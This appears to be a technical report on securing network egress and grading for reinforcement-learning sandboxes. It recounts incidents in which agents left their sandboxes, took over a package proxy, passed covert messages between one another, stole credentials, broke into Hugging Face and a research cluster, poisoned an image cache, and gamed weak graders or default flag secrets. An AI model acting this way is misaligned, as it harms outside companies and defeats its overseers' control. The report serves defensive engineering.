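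The simplest check for these faults is to run the tests on the untouched code, where they should fail, and on the reference fix, where they should pass. This must be done in the sealed environment, since tests that need the network will otherwise appear to work. The check doesn't show whether the instructions are adequate, because whoever wrote the reference fix knew what the tests required. To test the instructions, Dan and colleagues gave each edited task to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, and accepted the edit only if that engineer's solution passed. The review took 23 engineers 404 hours. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, and at least one model has solved each of the 642 that remain.

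A training set with tens of thousands of tasks is too large for this. Du and colleagues started with 36,884 candidates and cut them to 21,681 with automatic rules and test builds. They then had a model try each task four times and kept the 2,699 that it solved between one and three times. If the model solved a task without cheating, the task is probably solvable. But the filter also discards many sound tasks, because a model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail all four about 66% of the time. A developer who wants to keep hard tasks needs other evidence that they are solvable.

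Sound tasks can still break during a run. In one LEGO-RL run, only 60 of 172 rollouts reached the grader because the tasks had failed to set up. The validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150 as a result, which looked like a collapse of the policy.

Like LEGO-RL, *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on a mixture of tasks, excludes such failures from the update and from the comparison between rollouts. It defines a rollout's advantage as its reward minus the mean reward of the others. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, four fail and two crash. If the crashes count as zeros, each success has an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each crashed rollout gets −2/7, or about −0.29, even though the policy did not cause the crash. If the crashes are excluded, each success has an advantage of 1 − 1/5, or 0.80, and the crashed rollouts have no effect.

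### Letting the policy report a broken task

A policy may be the first to discover that a task is impossible, and it should have a better option than forging a package or looking for a way out of the sandbox. Unsolvable tasks also contributed to OpenAI's incidents of 2026. A developer could give the policy a command that ends the rollout and reports what is missing, but would need to choose carefully how to reward its use.

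If every report earned a fixed reward of 0.2, the policy would do best to report any task it had less than a 20% chance of solving. The policy would also learn to give up if reports, like crashes, had no effect on training. An honest failure has a negative advantage whenever another attempt succeeds, so reporting would be better than trying and failing.

The platform should therefore check the report before accepting it. It could start a fresh copy of the environment, apply the reference fix and run the tests. If the tests fail, it removes the task and rewards the report. If they pass, it counts the report as a failure and sends a sample of such reports to an engineer, because the instructions may still be incomplete. Some false reports are likely. When automated audits flagged 200 SWE-Bench Pro tasks as faulty, the engineers working with Dan and colleagues rejected the complaints about 45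 of them.

### Environments from agents, public hubs and vendors

Agents on DeepSeek's platform build environments, which the platform saves as disk snapshots. Huang and colleagues explain that an agent can take a snapshot at any point and that each snapshot records only the changes, so DeepSeek needs no separate system for building images. The agents also receive rules for keeping environments efficient.

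A builder often has to run the tests against a correct solution to confirm that they work, which may leave traces of the answer in temporary files, command histories or compiled code. DeepSeek gives builders separate accounts and clears leftovers from the writable part of the disk, but this clean-up removes only what its designers thought of. A developer could also search the finished image for distinctive lines from the reference fix. Rebuilding the image from a script on a clean worker would be safer still, because the builder's disk would never become part of the environment.

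Environments from public collections should be treated with the same suspicion as any outside package. Liu and colleagues report that most of the public training sets they used came with the full git history. SWE-bench's maintainers removed future commits from their images, but Jain found that Cursor's copies predated the fix. Pinning an image by its digest would also have preserved the leak, because a pinned image does not receive later corrections. CAIS corrected its own copy of SWE-Bench Pro and warned that the images in the official registry of Harbor, a widely used evaluation tool, might still be vulnerable. Developers should therefore seal every environment they import, even if the supplier has already done so.

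Many public tasks also have poor graders. Liu and colleagues examined 21,099 tasks from three public collections and rejected 15% because the tests did not run or did not separate the faulty code from the fixed code. An AI agent then wrote wrong solutions to the remaining 17,861 tasks and graded them. For 5,351 tasks (30%), a plausible wrong solution earned the full reward. One task asked for a function that inverts black-and-white images, but its test called the function without checking the result, so a solution that returned the image unchanged passed.

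The team then had an AI agent strengthen the weak tests and trained two copies of a model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stronger ones. The copy with stronger tests solved 59.1% of the held-out problems after 200 steps. The other copy had not exceeded 55.5% after 350 steps. Most of these comparisons used a single run, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the copy with stronger tests led at every step measured.

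Environments bought from a vendor need the same inspection. The contract could also require the build script, the reference solution and a list of everything the environment downloads, so that the buyer can rebuild the image and repeat the vendor's tests. The buyer should run the vendor's grader in a separate sandbox, because it is outside code that determines what the model learns. After a breach like the one at Mercor, even an honest vendor can deliver files that an intruder has changed.

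### Whether sealed tasks teach too little

The main objection to sealed environments is that engineers do not work in them. They search for error messages, read current documentation and install new packages. If someone upstream has already fixed a bug, finding that fix is good engineering. A policy trained only on sealed tasks never practises these skills or learns to cope with a slow server or an outdated web page.

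Some developers train on live work instead. According to the blog post *the agent learns to dodge* (2026), Cursor serves versions of its model to real users, turns the outcomes into rewards, and completes a full training cycle about every five hours. The post also reports that the model found shortcuts there too, so training with real users still requires a sound reward.

Jain accepts part of the objection. Evaluations that test how well a model uses the context of a real codebase should leave access open. Cursor prefers to write such tests from private repositories, whose fixes are not on the public web. The same choice would work in training, where open access is a problem when the model is rewarded for an answer that is already public. But private tasks are scarcer, and the stray token in *SlackBench* shows that private answers can leak too.

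Developers can also bring part of the outside world into the sandbox, most simply by recording traffic. A developer runs the task once with the network open, stores every request and response, and replays the responses during rollouts. This works for tests that always make the same requests, probably including some of the nine that Liu and colleagues had to exclude. A policy that explores, however, will get an error whenever it requests a page that wasn't recorded.

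A web snapshot gives the policy more freedom. The developer saves a large collection of pages, adds a local search engine, and lets the policy read any of them. Every page must date from before the fix, or the snapshot will contain the answer. Saved pages also make results easier to compare, since the live web changes between checkpoints. To keep its measurements stable, *Maco-RL* tracked its model's progress using only the tasks in one benchmark that needed no internet access. But a snapshot can't respond to actions, so a policy can't use it to practise sending a message or placing an order.

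Simulated services can respond to requests. A simulated chat server, for example, stores messages and returns them in response to later requests, and the developer can reset it after each rollout. *SlackBench* compared its simulated tools for the workplace chat service Slack with the official ones and found that agents generally scored about the same with both. They did slightly better with the official tools in some settings, perhaps because their developers had trained them on those tools. The comparison covers only evaluation, and in training a policy would have many more chances to find differences between the simulation and the real service, and could learn to exploit them. A developer could test for this by occasionally running checkpoints against the real service, without using the results as rewards.

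## December 2025 to July 2026: agents reach the internet through permitted paths

Developers who close a sandbox's network often leave one exception, usually a package proxy, because many tasks need software that the image lacks. In 2026, OpenAI's models used one to exchange messages, reach the internet and break into another company's servers. Teams affiliated with Alibaba had described a smaller case in December 2025, which they noticed only because a cloud firewall raised an alarm.

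### ROME and the firewall alarm

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how these teams trained ROME, an open-source model that writes code and uses tools. During reinforcement learning, ROME attempted about 2,000 tasks in sandboxes managed by a platform called ROCK. Each sandbox had its own egress policy, which specified the outside addresses it could contact and by what route. A small proxy program enforced the policy.

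Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The engineers first suspected an intruder or a mistake in the outbound rules. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with the rollout records. The traffic consistently coincided with rollouts in which the model called tools and ran code. The model's logs for those rollouts showed that it had started the steps that led to the traffic.

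In the most striking case, the policy opened a reverse tunnel from a cloud machine to an outside address. A firewall that blocks incoming connections does not stop such a tunnel, because the machine inside starts the connection. The outside machine can then send commands back through it. The policy also mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for training. No task included instructions to do either, and neither was needed to complete a task.

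The matching timestamps are good evidence that the traffic came from rollouts, but weaker evidence of why it happened. The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but its account of the incident includes no logs, dates or count of violations. It also omits which checkpoints were involved, what the egress policy allowed at the time, and whether the rollouts that mined cryptocurrency earned higher rewards. Without the commands the model ran, a reader can't rule out that it installed a package with a hidden miner, like the poisoned Ultralytics release of 2024. The paper does say that the model started the relevant steps "proactively", which counts against that explanation.

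The team sorted the unsafe behaviour into three categories and wrote training examples of safe conduct, but gave no figures for how common each category was. ROCK's rules had not stopped the traffic, either because they allowed it or because it bypassed the proxy program. The alarm came from a separate layer that the cloud provider managed.

### OpenAI's shared package proxy

OpenAI ran both training and evaluation rollouts in containers, most of them without direct internet access. To install packages, the containers contacted Artifactory, a package proxy from JFrog that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory had internet access and could reach the public registries. Some workloads could also read web pages through a separate, centrally controlled web cache.

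Many workloads shared one Artifactory credential, which let them upload files as well as download packages, although installing a package requires only a download. OpenAI calls a model working on one task an agent, so each rollout has its own agent. With this credential, any agent could upload a file that other agents could read.

| Dates in 2026 | Kind of run | Route the agents used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
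| 8 to 26 May | Training | Package proxy and web cache | Notes between rollouts, then internet access |
| 26 June to 4 July | Evaluation | Package proxy, with administrator rights | Control of the proxy, then an outage |
| 8 to 13 July | Evaluation | Rebuilt package proxy | Intrusion at Hugging Face |
| 13 to 19 July | Evaluation | A stolen signing key and a kernel flaw | Control of a research cluster at OpenAI |

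### May: notes about missing files

On 8 May, a policy in a training run received a spreadsheet task that linked to files on Google Drive. It could not reach the files, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. The policy tried to make Artifactory fetch them through server-side request forgery, an attack that gets a server to contact an address on the attacker's behalf. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. OpenAI's timeline also lists a file that agents wrote on 20 April, but does not give its purpose.

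Four days later, in another training run, the policy needed a protein database file that its environment lacked. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory asking anyone who found the file to upload it. OpenAI published a line of the policy's reasoning that rated the idea unlikely to work. The next day, other agents came across such notes and began adding their own. OpenAI describes the result as a message board. The agents didn't need to exploit a security flaw to build it, because the shared credential already allowed uploads.

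By 26 May, agents had succeeded where the first one failed, using a flaw in Artifactory to make it fetch outside pages for them. They relied partly on what others had posted on the board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload misused the web cache. They found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the public web, and used them to create a repository on the site. One agent then published a small program there that forwarded web requests. Minutes later, agents used it to search Google for a missing file. The web cache, which OpenAI had provided under central controls, passed on requests that changed things on someone else's website.

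*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the order of events from a conference talk by OpenAI. Willison first wondered whether the speakers had said "training run" when they meant an evaluation, but they also mentioned a reward signal, so he concluded that OpenAI was training a model. On 11 June, OpenAI started training another model, which it called "highly persistent". The new model had access to the same Artifactory server and could read notes that earlier models had left. Its description matches that of the research model OpenAI later held mainly responsible for the July intrusion.

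Agents could therefore pass information from one training run to another without it going through the weights. They may also have learned the habit of looking for such information. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply in one of the training runs behind the research model. The company thinks the habit began with tasks in which it gave agents an official tool for working together. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's evidence comes from a later review of the models' reasoning and does not separate the effect of the official tool from that of the improvised board.

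### 26 June to 6 July: administrator access and a rebuild

The next events took place in ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability.

On 26 June, agents found a flaw in how Artifactory renewed access tokens and used it to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. They created their own accounts and, from 29 June, ran commands on the server through plugins. OpenAI received an alert the day after the first break-in but let the evaluation continue. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports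 that this outage prompted the investigation that uncovered the compromise.

OpenAI's engineers took the server offline and brought up a rebuilt one early on 6 July. They removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the functions agents had exploited, and limited the kinds of requests agents could send. The rebuild also erased the message board, whose significance the people leading the response didn't yet understand. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

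### The second breach

The rebuilt server kept agents off the internet for less than 47 hours. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but just after midnight UTC on 8 July an agent loaded the public bug tracker of an open-source project. Artifactory still fetched outside content for the sandboxes, and agents had found another way to choose what it fetched.

They also rebuilt the message board that day by creating folders in Artifactory's cache and writing messages in the folder names. OpenAI had removed the shared credential, but creating a folder did not require a credential.

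Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied this period from inside OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Their counts are approximate because they relied on another OpenAI model to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they expect it made errors they did not catch.

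Wijk and colleagues also describe an earlier board that relied on Artifactory's cache. Agents asked Artifactory for discussion pages with made-up names, and it cached the names where other agents could see them. A proxy that lets clients see one another's requests can therefore carry messages even if it accepts no uploads. Agents noticed the package downloads of others working in parallel before they began communicating deliberately.

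OpenAI's other network controls worked in at least one case. They blocked one of the two agents that took over their virtual machines on 9 July when it tried to contact the internet directly. The agent then went through Artifactory.

The board let agents do things that none could have done alone. Some left scripts in their sandboxes to report on the grader after the agents had submitted an answer and stopped running. A few of these scripts sent messages back. Stopping every leftover process and closing the network before grading, as some of the sealed coding environments do, would have prevented this.

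Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched used the board, but most of those users eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Some refused, and one wrote that breaking into Hugging Face's servers was "clearly unethical". Others recognised that the work was outside their task but continued, and one of them did so after another agent posted the word "GO".

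### The intrusion at Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public data set and posted them on the board. All of them could be used to upload files. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a specially made data set that caused Hugging Face's server to reveal some of its files, including credentials for its internal systems. That afternoon another agent used a template injection flaw, in which a program mistakenly runs part of its input as code, to execute commands on a server.

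The agents went from that first server to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours. In all, they ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The agents routed some of this work through a program that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left accessible without a login.

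On 13 July agents also reached Hugging Face's build system. They used a stolen key to edit a private repository, propose the change for review, and trigger an automated job that contacted an outside address. Nobody merged or released the change, and Hugging Face shut the agents out that day. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company had seen no sign of tampering with its public models, data sets or software supply chain.

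OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials its investigators had found. Hugging Face had already replaced some of them in response to the attack. The next day, in its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain solutions to the test.

Wijk and colleagues instead say that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the grader. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags, because ExploitGym's method was public and the evaluation used its default secret value. But they had also read the benchmark's paper, and believed the grader would check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flags, and the attack did not improve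 their scores.

A default secret in a grader is as unsafe as a default password on a server. Changing the secret would have kept agents from calculating the flags, but agents given impossible tasks would still have had a reason to look for another way to cheat.

### A trusted image name with other content

Agents also tampered with container images. On 9 July, during an evaluation, they uploaded their own image to an outside storage account and exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory's image cache. Artifactory fetched their image but stored it under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym, so a workload that requested the trusted image could have received the agents' image instead. The plan was for the target machine to restart from the agents' image, which would have let them run commands on it and complete the task. OpenAI confirmed that the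 substitution worked but found no evidence that any workload downloaded or ran the image. Wijk and colleagues also saw agents place modified targets in the cache but never saw Artifactory deliver one. As in the Ultralytics attack, a less trusted job had written to a cache that other jobs relied on. Requesting the trusted image by its digest would have exposed the substitution.

### A stolen signing key

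Also on 13 July, agents took control of Artifactory a second time. They made it fetch a malicious package from the same outside account, and a flaw in the code that processed packages let them run commands on the server. There they found the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials, so they could create new credentials at any time.

On 19 July, agents powered by a different research model found decryption material and code that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache that anyone on the network could read. They recovered the signing key and used it to make themselves administrators, as the earlier agents had. By the end of the day, agents had also escaped a container and gained control of a research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's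 own security monitoring tool.

### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of them, or 22%. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

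Some of this difference may arise because agents spend more time on impossible tasks. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board, and an agent that cannot find an answer has more reason to spend its whole budget. But impossibility itself also seems to contribute. According to the May notes, the first agents to misuse Artifactory were looking for files that their tasks needed but their environments lacked.

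Removing every unsolved task from the benchmark could discard some that are solvable and keep some that are broken. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to complete with the flaw the agent is told to use. That is 269 to 359 tasks, well above the 198 that remain unsolved. If the estimate is right, models found correct flags for at least 71 tasks that cannot be solved as intended, perhaps by using a different flaw or by cheating. A developer who removed only the unsolved tasks would keep these 71, and training on them would reward the policy for working around its instructions.

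Bug-fixing tasks come with a reference fix, but ExploitGym tasks may have no reference attack to run, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable at all. OpenAI says it is extending the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. When a task has no reference attack, such a grader would have to score an agent's claim that the task is impossible without a known answer to check it against.

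### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta each disclosed, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

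Meta's case became public in August, when CNN reported it in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's followed in September, and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) described how the model had entered companies' systems during a test.

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a proxy to get out, whereas the Claude models in Anthropic's cases were on a network that was already open. The Claude models also had a reason to think their targets were fake, while several of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was a real company outside their task. Anthropic still judged the Claude models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

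The malicious package is another reason for developers to close the network. The package attacks on LiteLLM and other projects threatened people who installed the software, and here a developer's own test created the same kind of threat to people outside the company. Telling a model that it is in a simulation does not protect them. Before each run, the platform could try to contact several outside addresses from inside the sandbox and cancel the run if any of them responds. This check would probably have caught the mistake at Anthropic, but not the path through Artifactory, which opened only when an agent sent the right kind of request.

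### Build rules that would have helped

Closing the network during rollouts, as hermetic builds do, would have blocked ROME's tunnel and kept OpenAI's agents from reaching Artifactory. It would also have stopped the Claude models, provided somebody checked that the network was closed. SLSA Level 3 would not have been enough, because it does not require a closed network. The incidents are a strong argument for applying SLSA's postponed hermetic requirement to training platforms, even if most software projects never adopt it.

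The drawback is that every package has to be in the image before a rollout starts. A platform that can't manage this for all its tasks could give each run its own proxy, filled beforehand with approved packages and unable to fetch anything else. Agents could not have reached the internet through such a proxy, and deleting it after the run would have erased any messages. Agents in the same run could still communicate through their shared proxy, so the platform would also have to stop them from writing to it or seeing each other's requests.

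Level 3 forbids builds from influencing one another, mainly so that one job cannot corrupt another's output. On OpenAI's message board, agents also changed what other agents were willing and able to do. An agent that would have failed alone could use the board to learn how to reach the internet, get a stolen credential, and receive encouragement from others.

Sharing the upload credential was the same kind of mistake that let the npm worm spread and gave an intruder control of LiteLLM's repositories. A separate, download-only credential for each rollout would have prevented the first notes in May and let investigators trace each request to its rollout. It would not have stopped the folder messages in July, because Artifactory accepted those without a login. OpenAI also needed to apply SLSA's rule about signing keys to Artifactory, which held its key on the server that opened the agents' packages.

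JFrog, which makes Artifactory, draws a different lesson in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), arguing that the speed of repairs is now the most important factor in security. It notes that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Quick patches did not protect OpenAI, whose agents found new flaws in the repaired server within two days, though they do matter to JFrog's other customers, who could face attackers with the same techniques. According to JFrog, the whole chain of events took 3 million GPU hours. Few criminals could use that much computing to attack one product, but large AI developers routinely use computing on this scale, and any of it can go into searching for flaws if that is useful to a policy.

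Build practice helps less with how these incidents began. When a software build lacks a file, it stops with an error, and an engineer adds the file. In May, the policies kept trying instead, and the package proxy was one of the few things they could still reach.

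## July to December 2026: rebuilding the rules for outbound traffic

In July 2026, OpenAI's network rules blocked most sandboxes from the internet but let them contact a package proxy that had internet access. OpenAI has since rebuilt those rules. Engineers at DeepSeek, Snowflake and Amazon also published the network rules for their training platforms. All four companies now block most outbound traffic by default but enforce the block in different places and make different exceptions.

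Amazon's platform runs on a shared Kubernetes cluster. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 3 and 17 October the platform created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs on coding tasks.

### Who can change the rules

An egress policy is weakest when enforced inside the sandbox. Package installers and many other programs send their requests to a proxy named in a setting, but a model with a shell can read and delete that setting. Liu and colleagues, who built the Arctic-SWE training system, therefore use proxy settings only to help programs find the proxy, and enforce the limits in the network.

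Filter rules are harder to tamper with when a companion container installs them. Kubernetes starts containers in groups called pods, and the containers in a pod share a network connection. A companion container with permission to administer that connection can install rules for the whole pod. The sandbox lacks this permission, so the model can't remove the rules even with root access (full administrator rights) inside the sandbox.

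The host machine can also filter each sandbox's traffic from outside the pod. A model would have to escape to the host to change that filter. With cluster network rules, administrators write one set of rules for a class of workloads, and network software on every host applies it. The software that starts sandboxes then doesn't have to install anything for each one, but anyone with the right cluster credentials can rewrite the rules for all of them.

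An independent firewall sits outside the cluster and has its own administrators and credentials, so a model that controlled the whole cluster would still have to get past it. Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which produced the alerts about ROME, was separate from the training platform in this way.

| Enforcement point | Who could change the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Settings inside the sandbox | The model, with one command | Proxy setting for a package installer |
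| Privileged companion container | The software that starts sandboxes, or a model that takes over the kernel | Sandman |
| Filter on the host | The host's administrators, or a model that escapes to the host | DeepSeek |
| Cluster network rules | Cluster administrators, or a model with their credentials | Arctic-SWE |
| Independent firewall | A separate network team | OpenAI's new design |

The table ranks the options by how hard the rules are to change, but where a filter sits also matters. A firewall at the edge of a cluster handles traffic from thousands of sandboxes and may not be able to identify which rollout sent it. Traffic between two sandboxes in the same cluster doesn't pass through it at all. A filter close to the sandbox handles both problems better, so a platform needs at least one edge firewall and at least one filter close to the sandbox.

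### DeepSeek's rules for each stage of a task

DeepSeek's training software specifies which domains or package mirrors each task may use. Huang and colleagues explain that the platform turns these permissions into an allowlist for each sandbox. It enforces the list with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel. These programs check the address, port and protocol of the sandbox's traffic and reject anything not on the list.

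The platform can replace the list while a sandbox is running, because different stages of a task need different connections. For example, an agent that prepares an environment may need a public package registry, while the policy that later attempts the task may need no network access.

When the rules change partway through a task, a program could keep using a connection that it opened under the earlier rules, because some filters check only new connections. The platform should close existing connections whenever it tightens the list. The training software should also decide when a stage ends, without relying on a message from the sandbox.

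The grading sandbox should have no more network access than the rollout did, apart from a proxy that serves only the packages the tests need. When Liu and colleagues evaluate models on SWE-Bench Pro, they block the network while the model works but provide a proxy during grading, because some tests download packages. Those tests also run the model's code, so a patch could include code that waits for grading and then uses the connection.

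Closing the network during grading can also change the results. Yan and colleagues graded the official fixes for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified under varied conditions, and blocking outbound traffic changed the verdict on 11 of them. A developer therefore has to choose the network setting before checking the tasks and keep it for the whole run. Sandman tests the connection from inside each grading sandbox and compares the result with the training job's declared setting.

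DeepSeek's filters also can't always distinguish one website from another, because they check addresses, and many sites that use the same hosting company share one. Permission to contact one site may therefore open others. The filters can't distinguish downloads from uploads either. A proxy that reads each request can make both distinctions, and the filters are then most useful for forcing all traffic through the proxy.

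### Arctic-SWE's test at startup

Arctic-SWE combines a filter and a proxy. Its cluster rules block all direct outbound traffic from sandboxes except a tunnel back to the trainer and connections to a package proxy, which requires a login and serves only the sandboxes.

Every sandbox also runs a short test at startup, trying to connect to three addresses where cloud providers run metadata servers. If any of them responds, the platform aborts the rollout.

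The test is useful because it checks what the network does, which a review of the intended configuration can't show. One of the three addresses uses IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, so the test can also catch a rule written only for the older one. But it would miss a mistake that opened access to the public internet while leaving the metadata servers blocked. A more thorough version would also try public websites and an outside name lookup, the route that the malicious PyTorch package of 2022 used.

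The startup test should also include the connections that a task needs. If the package proxy doesn't respond, the task may be impossible. The platform should record either kind of failure as an environment fault and exclude the rollout from training.

### Six pods that reached the internet

Sandman's outbound guard is a set of filter rules inside each pod. It blocks everything except traffic within the pod and replies to connections opened from outside. The trainer can therefore send a command to the sandbox and receive the output, but a program in the sandbox can't open a connection to the outside. Helper containers install the rules before the sandbox starts.

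Yan and colleagues ran a live check on six pods labeled as cut off from the internet and found that all six could reach it. A Kubernetes label is only a tag and has no effect unless other software acts on it. Amazon had two versions of the program that creates sandboxes, and only the patched one installed the rules for outbound traffic. The six pods came from the other version, which attached the label without the rules.

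A control fails open if traffic gets through when it is missing or broken, and fails closed if traffic stops. For example, an electric lock fails open if it releases the door in a power cut, which is right for a fire exit but wrong for a vault. Yan and colleagues designed the outbound guard to fail closed, but the system around it failed open because a pod could start without a guard.

The consequences were small. The six were test pods, and all 2,540 pods that already carried the label in that part of the cluster did have the guard. Amazon changed the program so that it attaches the label only if it also installs the rules. Similarly, Kubernetes accepts its own network rules even if the cluster's network software doesn't support them, in which case they do nothing. In both cases, an engineer who inspected the configuration would find it correct and would discover the fault only by trying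 to connect.

### Connections into the sandbox

An earlier version of Sandman blocked outbound traffic from some sandboxes but accepted commands from any machine that could contact them. In another live check, an unrelated pod ran commands inside sandboxes with the outbound guard. Someone with this access to a grading sandbox could have changed its files and therefore the reward. Amazon kept no logs of these commands, so it can't rule out past misuse.

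Sandman now requires a separate token for each sandbox on every request except health checks. An inbound guard accepts connections only from the training job's own pods and the host machine. A model with root access might find the token for its own sandbox, but that token would not work on any other sandbox.

Sandman's isolation remains weak in other respects. Its containers share the host's kernel, and the model's code runs as root. Yan and colleagues say they do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour on the cluster. They considered gVisor, but it only partly supports the packet filter that the outbound guard uses. A developer who changes the isolation tier therefore has to retest the network rules.

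Amazon's cluster also shows why a second layer matters. Sandboxes without the outbound guard could get tokens from the metadata server because the cloud setting that limits how far these requests can travel was too loose. Amazon hasn't changed that setting, so the guard is the only protection. Sandman's account can't create cluster network rules, which may be why its engineers put the rules inside the pods.

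### What the guards cost

With both guards, the median time to create a sandbox rose from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. Over 3 million sandboxes, the extra 1.5 seconds add up to

3,000,000 × 1.5 s = 4,500,000 s = 1,250 sandbox-hours.

This is an estimate of what the guards would have cost, because the October runs used earlier versions of Sandman without the inbound guard. At the list prices that Yan and colleagues use, a machine that holds 21 standard sandboxes costs $4.75 an hour, so 1,250 sandbox-hours would cost about $280. The GPUs for the same 122 runs would cost about $430,000.

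The delay could matter more than the rent if it leaves GPUs idle. Yan and colleagues found that waiting for a rollout's sandbox took at most 0.9% of training time, because other rollouts continue in the meantime. Waiting for a fresh grading sandbox took 4.5 to 6.8%. Sandman also took longer to deliver a burst of 10,000 sandboxes with both guards (315 seconds) than without them (237 to 282 seconds).

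These delays are too small to justify leaving the guards out. A developer could try to recover the time by preparing grading sandboxes in advance, but in Amazon's tests this more than doubled the processor time reserved for sandboxes and did not clearly speed up training.

### A package proxy for untrusted clients

Companies usually run package proxies for their own programmers, who have little reason to attack them. Such a proxy fetches missing packages on request, accepts uploads, opens packages to index their contents and shares one cache among all users. OpenAI's agents misused all four features. A proxy for training sandboxes should leave these features out.

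1. Fill the proxy before the run. A separate loader with internet access reads a list of packages that engineers have approved, downloads them and checks their digests. It takes no requests from sandboxes.
2. Remove the proxy's route to the internet, and have a firewall outside the proxy enforce this. An attacker who took over the proxy would then gain no way out.
3. Serve the packages as plain files. The proxy should have no plugins, no search and no code that opens a package. It should hold no signing key or administrator account.
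4. Make the storage read-only. The proxy should answer every request for an unknown file with the same error and store nothing about it.
5. Give each run its own download credential, which expires when the run ends. A separate credential for each rollout is better still.
6. Use a separate copy of the proxy for each run, delete it afterwards, and keep the logs where no sandbox can read them.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong, because a server that accepts no uploads can still reveal to one client what another has done. OpenAI's agents wrote messages in the names of pages and folders that the proxy stored. Download counts, "last used" dates and lists of recent requests could be used the same way. Even a cache without a visible list can pass on a signal, because a file that another client has already requested arrives faster. Filling the proxy beforehand with every file it can serve removes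 that difference.

Rollouts could still signal to each other by overloading the proxy and measuring the slowdown. This channel would be slow and unreliable, and limiting each sandbox's requests would make it slower, but it can't be ruled out completely on any shared server. A task that needs strict separation should have its packages in the image and run without a proxy.

The main drawback of a prefilled proxy is that engineers have to predict which packages a policy will need. If a solution needs a package that nobody listed, the policy has to solve the task another way. Engineers can read the logs after a run and add packages that were reasonable to request, but they should not automate this step. Language models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker could publish malware under a name that a model often invents. An automatic loader would then bring that malware into every later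 run.

A proxy must also be reliable. DeepSeek runs several copies of each package mirror behind one address, and its network switches redirect traffic within seconds when a copy stops responding. Read-only storage makes such copies simple to run because they don't need to exchange updates.

### What an allowed service can reach

If a sandbox's allowlist contains only a package proxy, but that proxy may fetch any public web page for its clients, the sandbox can read any public web page too. OpenAI calls this transitive access, and its new rules for high-risk workloads forbid it along with direct access.

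Many ordinary services can provide indirect internet access. DeepSeek's policies obtained code from GitHub through a proxy for Go packages. During the July incident, one of OpenAI's agents used a public screenshot service as a web browser. The service loaded a page that contacted other websites, and the agent read the results from the screenshot. Code-hosting sites may also run automated jobs for anyone who can edit a repository, and those jobs usually have internet access.

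A service that only stores files can also be a path out if outsiders can reach the same files. OpenAI's agents used a public data set on Hugging Face to send commands to machines they had taken over and collect the output, so they didn't need a direct connection to those machines.

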